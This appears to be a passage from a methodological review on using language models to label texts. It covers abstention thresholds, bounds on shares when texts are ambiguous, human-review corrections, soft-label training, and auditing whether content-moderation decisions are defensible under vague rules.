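Abstention means accepting a label only if its confidence reaches a threshold and leaving the other texts to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) formally defines the aim as finding the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping their error rate below a chosen level. The researcher looks for this threshold using a separate set of labelled texts.

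Suppose a researcher has reference labels for 200 texts and will tolerate errors in 5% of the accepted labels:

| Threshold | Labels accepted | Errors among them | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 140 | 7 | 5% | 70% |
| 0.70 | 170 | 14 | 8% | 85% |
| None | 200 | 26 | 13% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.80 meets the target in this sample and covers 70% of the texts, but seven errors in 140 labels are also compatible with a true error rate of about 9%. A more cautious researcher starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it only while so few errors would be improbable if the true error rate were 5%. At a threshold of 0.95, 60 labels without an error would then occur only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time, so this threshold passes at the usual 5% level. At 0.90, three or fewer errors in 100 labels would occur 26% of the time,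 so the researcher keeps 0.95. This choice reduces coverage from 70% to 30%, and a larger labelled sample would recover some of it.

The right confidence threshold may differ greatly from the target accuracy. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a component trained to score an agent's answers accepted 62% of them at a threshold of 0.53, and 95% of those accepted were correct. Without filtering, accuracy was 81%. These figures imply that about 42% of the remaining answers were wrong, so human review was well targeted. When a language model judged the answers instead, it could accept only 0.5% of them at a similar accuracy target.

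A confidence threshold set at a round number such as 0.9 has no such guarantee. With a threshold of 0.9, Ibrahim and Zaki found that the decision model Jev kept a median of 37.6% of the texts, with a median accuracy of 81.5%. They had predicted at least 85% before the study. Jev was more useful as the first step of a cascade, which sends low-confidence texts to a stronger model. The cascade matched or exceeded the stronger model alone at a quarter to half of its cost. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) had earlier combined a cascade with a statistical guarantee for models that judge chatbot answers. Its method achieved over 80% agreement with people while covering almost 80% of the cases, on data where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement.

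### Abstaining where annotators would disagree

A confidence threshold will accept a label for a text that people disagree about if the model's confidence is high. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in hate speech detection with *Crowd-Calibrator*. They trained a small model for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 comments, and combined the predictions to estimate how a crowd would vote. The system abstains if the main classifier's soft label is too far from this estimate. For example, it would abstain if the classifier gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 but the crowd was expected to split 60 to 40.

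The distance between the classifier and the predicted crowd is zero if both are at 0.55, even though neither gives a clear answer. Khurana and colleagues therefore added the classifier's entropy to the score, which makes abstention more likely in such cases.

On 3,200 comments from the same sources as the training data, the method did no better than an ordinary confidence threshold. At 85% accuracy, the ordinary threshold covered 88% of the comments; at 90% it covered 69%, and at 95% it covered 48%. On three other hate speech datasets, the method increased the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, by 0.16 on one (from 0.57 to 0.73) and by about 0.02 on the other two. These gains may be overstated because Khurana and colleagues reported results for the group of annotators that worked best on each dataset.

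More recent evidence also suggests that one model's confidence poorly predicts which comments people will dispute. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had GPT-5.4 Nano judge comments from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. They tried to identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement among annotators, choosing thresholds on 200 comments and testing them on 1,000 others. The stated confidence of a single prompted model had an AUROC of 0.61, and the split among the five answers had 0.66. Adding the similarity of the five written justifications to the split raised the AUROC to 0.72. The most promising sign of a dispute was similar reasoning with different conclusions, although Wawer and Chudziak don't claim that this explains why people disagree.

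### Putting bounds on a share

Passing a text to a person doesn't help if the codebook allows either label. Suppose 40 of 100 texts clearly belong to a category, 45 clearly don't, and 15 are undecidable. Discarding the 15 gives a share of 40/85 = 0.47, but this assumes they would divide like the others. Giving each a probability of 0.5 yields 0.475, but that choice is equally arbitrary.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range instead. Let $\hat{Y}_i$ be 1 if text *i* has the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the text is ambiguous. If the labels of the unambiguous texts are correct, the lowest possible share θ counts every ambiguous text as 0, and the highest counts every one as 1:

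$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \;\leq\; \theta \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\right]$$

In the example, the lower bound is 40/100 = 0.40 and the upper bound is (40 + 15)/100 = 0.55. The width of this range is always the share of ambiguous texts, so only a better definition can narrow it. Labelling more texts reduces only the sampling error. If the 100 texts are a random sample from a large collection, each bound has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the full range runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.65.

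The bounds treat each ambiguous text separately, but a single rule would often settle many of them at once. If all 15 are quotations, the share is 0.40 under one rule and 0.55 under the other, and no rule that treats all quotations alike gives 0.47. Reporting both shares with their rules is then more informative than reporting only the range.

Marking a clear text as ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, while failing to mark an ambiguous one can make it too narrow. The paper therefore recommends marking a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label can't be ruled out.

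### Correcting the bounds with a reviewed sample

People can't judge the ambiguity of every text in a large collection, so the paper uses cross-model disagreement as a substitute. This misses texts that the models agree on but the codebook leaves open. To correct for them, researchers review a random sample, including texts without disagreement, and adjust the ambiguity indicator:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}(A_i - \hat{A}_i)$$

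Here $\hat{A}_i$ is 1 if the models disagree, $S_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the text, and π is the probability of review. Suppose the models label 10,000 texts and disagree on 1,200. They agree that 4,200 of the other 8,800 have the label, so the uncorrected bounds are 0.42 and 0.54. People then review 500 texts chosen at random, so π = 0.05 and each reviewed text stands for 20.

| Review of 500 texts | Number | Of these, labelled 1 |
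|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, but the models agreed | 35 | 20 |
| Clear, but the models disagreed | 20 | 10 |

The first row shows that 35 × 20 = 700 ambiguous texts are missing from the count, and the second shows that 20 × 20 = 400 of the counted texts aren't ambiguous. The corrected number of ambiguous texts is 1,200 + 700 − 400 = 1,500. The lower bound loses 20 × 20 = 400 texts labelled 1 that turned out to be ambiguous and gains 10 × 20 = 200 that turned out to be clear, so it becomes (4,200 − 400 + 200)/10,000 = 0.40. The upper bound is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

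The correction works on average even when the substitute is poor, but a poor substitute saves little work. If 75 of the 500 reviewed texts are ambiguous, the review alone gives a share of 15% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Adding the models' disagreement reduces the standard error to only 1.5 points.

The same approach extends to regression. The paper revisits a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. People reviewed 200 passages and found 24 ambiguous, including one that called climate change a grave threat to human survival but didn't mention the Security Council, whose involvement was part of the definition. Each passage's label raises or lowers a regression coefficient by a known amount, so the lower bound comes from giving every ambiguous passage the label that lowers the coefficient, and the upper bound from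 giving each one the label that raises it. Across all 4,525 passages, the choice of labels could change the sign of a coefficient. The test is demanding because reaching the bounds may require labeling similar passages differently depending on which country was speaking. Still, a standard correction had given a much narrower range because it assumed that every passage had one right label.

### Keeping probabilities for regression

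Where a reference label is well defined but expensive to collect, soft labels can make a small human sample more useful. Wang and Li tested this on opinion in news sentences, hate speech and types of protest event. Their method starts with a model's prediction $g_i$ for every text and corrects it wherever a human label $y_i$ is available:

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

The regression then uses the corrected values as the outcome. The human labels remove the model's average error whether the prediction is a hard label or a probability. Random error depends on how much the differences $y_i - g_i$ vary.

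Suppose a model labels a group of texts "hateful", half with a probability of 0.95 and half with 0.55, and these probabilities are calibrated, so 75% of the labels are right. With hard labels, the differences between the assigned and correct values have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188. With probabilities, the variance is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.55 × 0.45, which is 0.148. This reduces the standard error of an estimated share for this group by about 11%. If every text had the same probability, there would be no gain, because the probabilities would add no information to the hard labels.

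In Wang and Li's tests, using a model's probabilities instead of its hard labels gave smaller errors after correction in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Errors fell by 3.4 to 20.8% when Wang and Li corrected the model's output directly, and by 0.6 to 4.1% when they first used the human labels to learn how the output relates to human judgement. With the learned correction, using probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6 to 12% for news sentences and 7 to 11% for protest events. For 150 hate speech comments, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to 5.7%, depending on the model.

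Without human correction, probabilities were better in only five of the nine combinations, so they do not replace human labels. Direct correction is also not always worth the effort. On hate speech, it gave larger errors than an estimate from the human labels alone for two of the three models, whereas the learned correction with probabilities always gave smaller errors than that estimate. On protest events, the uncorrected output had the smallest errors at the budget tested. A researcher couldn't know this without human labels for comparison, and the bias in that output would remain however many texts the model labelled.

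### Errors that statistical correction leaves in place

As the earlier simulation of protests showed, these corrections can't remove an error that the reference labels share. Halterman and Keith distinguish operational errors, which come from applying a definition wrongly, from conceptual errors, which come from an incomplete definition. To estimate a share, the standard correction subtracts the average difference between model and expert labels from the model's estimate:

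$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f(X_j) - Y_j\right)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's label for a text and $Y$ is the expert's. Suppose a study concerns peaceful protests, which appear in 24% of news articles, but its codebook doesn't mention violence. Experts who follow the codebook also count violent protests and find protests in 30% of articles. The model finds them in 34%. The correction subtracts the 4-point difference between the model and the experts and returns 30%, which is still 6 points too high.

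Halterman and Keith limit their argument to tasks where a complete codebook gives every text one right label. In this example, a reviewer who noticed the gap could mark the violent events as ambiguous and report a range of 24 to 30%. If nobody notices the gap, the bounds won't reflect the error either.

### Training on the annotators' disagreement

Labels also serve as training data for classifiers, which are usually trained on the voted label alone. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that where annotators legitimately disagree, the correct training target is the distribution of their labels. In the study's tests with small classifiers, training on the distributions raised accuracy on sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% and left it about the same on politeness ratings and ambiguous photographs.

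The classifiers' soft labels also moved closer to the annotators' labels. The paper reports an average reduction of 32% in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, but its detailed results show reductions of 32%, 16% and 13%, which average 20%. The correlation between the classifiers' entropy and the annotators' entropy rose by 61% on average. Much of that increase came from the sentence pairs, where the correlation more than doubled but reached only 0.28.

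Most datasets have too few annotators to give reliable label distributions. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes up for this by using annotators' confidence and second choices. An annotator who is 70% sure that a tweet supports vaccines and whose second choice is "hesitant" contributes 0.7 to the first label and 0.3 to the second, and the soft label is the average over annotators. With at most three annotators per tweet, an adjusted version of this method raised the F1 score from 73.1 to 75.2 and cut the calibration error from 0.198 to 0.099. The test set contained only tweets on which annotators had confidently agreed, so soft labels can help even with clear texts.

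Khurana and colleagues had less success on hate speech. Training on soft labels improved average calibration slightly, but coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 48% to 32%. This may be partly because of how they converted votes into soft labels. A comment with a single annotation got the same 0.73 as one that split five annotators 3 to 2, so the labels didn't distinguish a lack of data from disagreement.

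All three studies used labels from people, so they don't show that a language model's probabilities would work as well. The case for soft-label training also depends on why people disagree. If they disagree because a rule is missing, the classifier will need retraining once somebody adds it.

### Leaving a rule open on purpose

Some rules are deliberately vague. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) defend this approach for Reddit, where they both work. Broad principles let moderators handle unforeseen situations, whereas specific rules can create loopholes. For example, users can get around a ban on a list of insults by inventing new ones. O'Herlihy and Català draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that rules have a core of clear cases surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. In Hart's best-known example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers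 cars but may or may not cover an electric toy car.

Broadly worded rules leave more decisions ambiguous, an effect O'Herlihy and Català measured on the forum r/AskReddit. A language model checked 37,286 moderation decisions against three versions of the same rules and noted when the rules could also support the opposite decision. This happened in 18.2% of cases with only the headings of the rules, 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. For removals, the share fell from 32.0% with the headings to 10.2% with the full text. Much of the ambiguity in the headings was therefore unnecessary, since the moderators had already written down how to resolve it. A rule that states a broad principle and then gives examples can settle familiar cases and still apply to new ones.

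An open rule is easier to justify for making decisions than for measuring trends. A moderator can use judgement, give reasons and hear an appeal, but a researcher who compares comments from two different years needs the rule to mean the same thing in both. Otherwise, the trend may reflect a change in how the rule was interpreted.

### Judging whether a decision is defensible

If a rule allows two decisions, comparing a model's decisions with one human label will count some permissible decisions as errors. O'Herlihy and Català instead ask whether the written rules support the decision. Their auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the content, the rules, earlier cases and the proposed decision, and must cite a rule before giving a verdict. A decision is "robustly defensible" if a rule clearly supports it, "plausibly defensible" if the rules are ambiguous but could support it, and "indefensible"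 otherwise.

This standard was applied to more than 193,000 past decisions by a model, none of which affected users. In a sample weighted towards contested cases, the auditor found 87.3% of the decisions defensible, while the model's F1 score against human labels was 54.3%. Where moderators had removed content that the model would have kept, 80.6% of the model's decisions were defensible. However, about 6% of the decisions matched the human label but had no support in the rules.

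The gap of 33 percentage points exaggerates the difference between the two standards because F1 ignores content that both the model and the moderators kept, while the defensibility score includes it. The model disagreed with the human labels on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so it agreed on 66%. Comparing the defensibility score with this agreement rate instead of F1 gives a gap of about 21 points.

Whether those 21 points are correct decisions miscounted as errors or real errors that were excused depends on the auditor. It rated 19.4% of the disagreements indefensible, compared with about 9% of the cases where model and moderator agreed, so it does detect some difference between the two groups. But when rules only prohibit things, keeping content is easy to defend because it only requires that there be no clear violation. Moderators also enforce unwritten norms, and this standard counts a model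 as correct when it ignores them. Scoring a system that keeps everything would be a useful check.

O'Herlihy and Català recognise that the results could reflect the auditor's preferences. They reply, among other things, that an auditor biased towards the model would have given the model's decisions a low score. The opposite seems more likely, since a lenient auditor would find most decisions defensible. Their experiment with three versions of the rules is better evidence, because it shows that the auditor responds to the text of the rules. But the share of defensible decisions changed only from 97.4% to 98.1%, so the experiment doesn't show that the auditor can catch mistakes. People's ratings correlated with the auditor's at 0.66, but on only 30 cases. In another test, the auditor judged 100 contested cases 1,000 times each. Half the cases were chosen because its verdict tended to change.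 In 44 of the 100 cases, it called the same decision indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs.

Vague rules can also inflate this kind of score. Suppose a model labels 100 texts, 15 of them undecidable, and makes 10 errors on the other 85. If either label counts as correct for an undecidable text, the model scores 90%. If a vaguer codebook makes 30 more texts undecidable, including 6 of the 10 errors, the same labels score 96%. This didn't happen on r/AskReddit, where the vaguest rules had the lowest score. Reporting the share of undecidable texts next to the score would reveal any such inflation.

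A set of decisions can be unfair even if each one is defensible. If a rule against "hostile" comments permits either decision on a sarcastic remark, a moderator could remove such remarks by one party's supporters and leave up those by the other's. To detect this, an auditor has to compare decisions on similar comments, for instance by swapping the party names in a comment and checking whether the decision changes.
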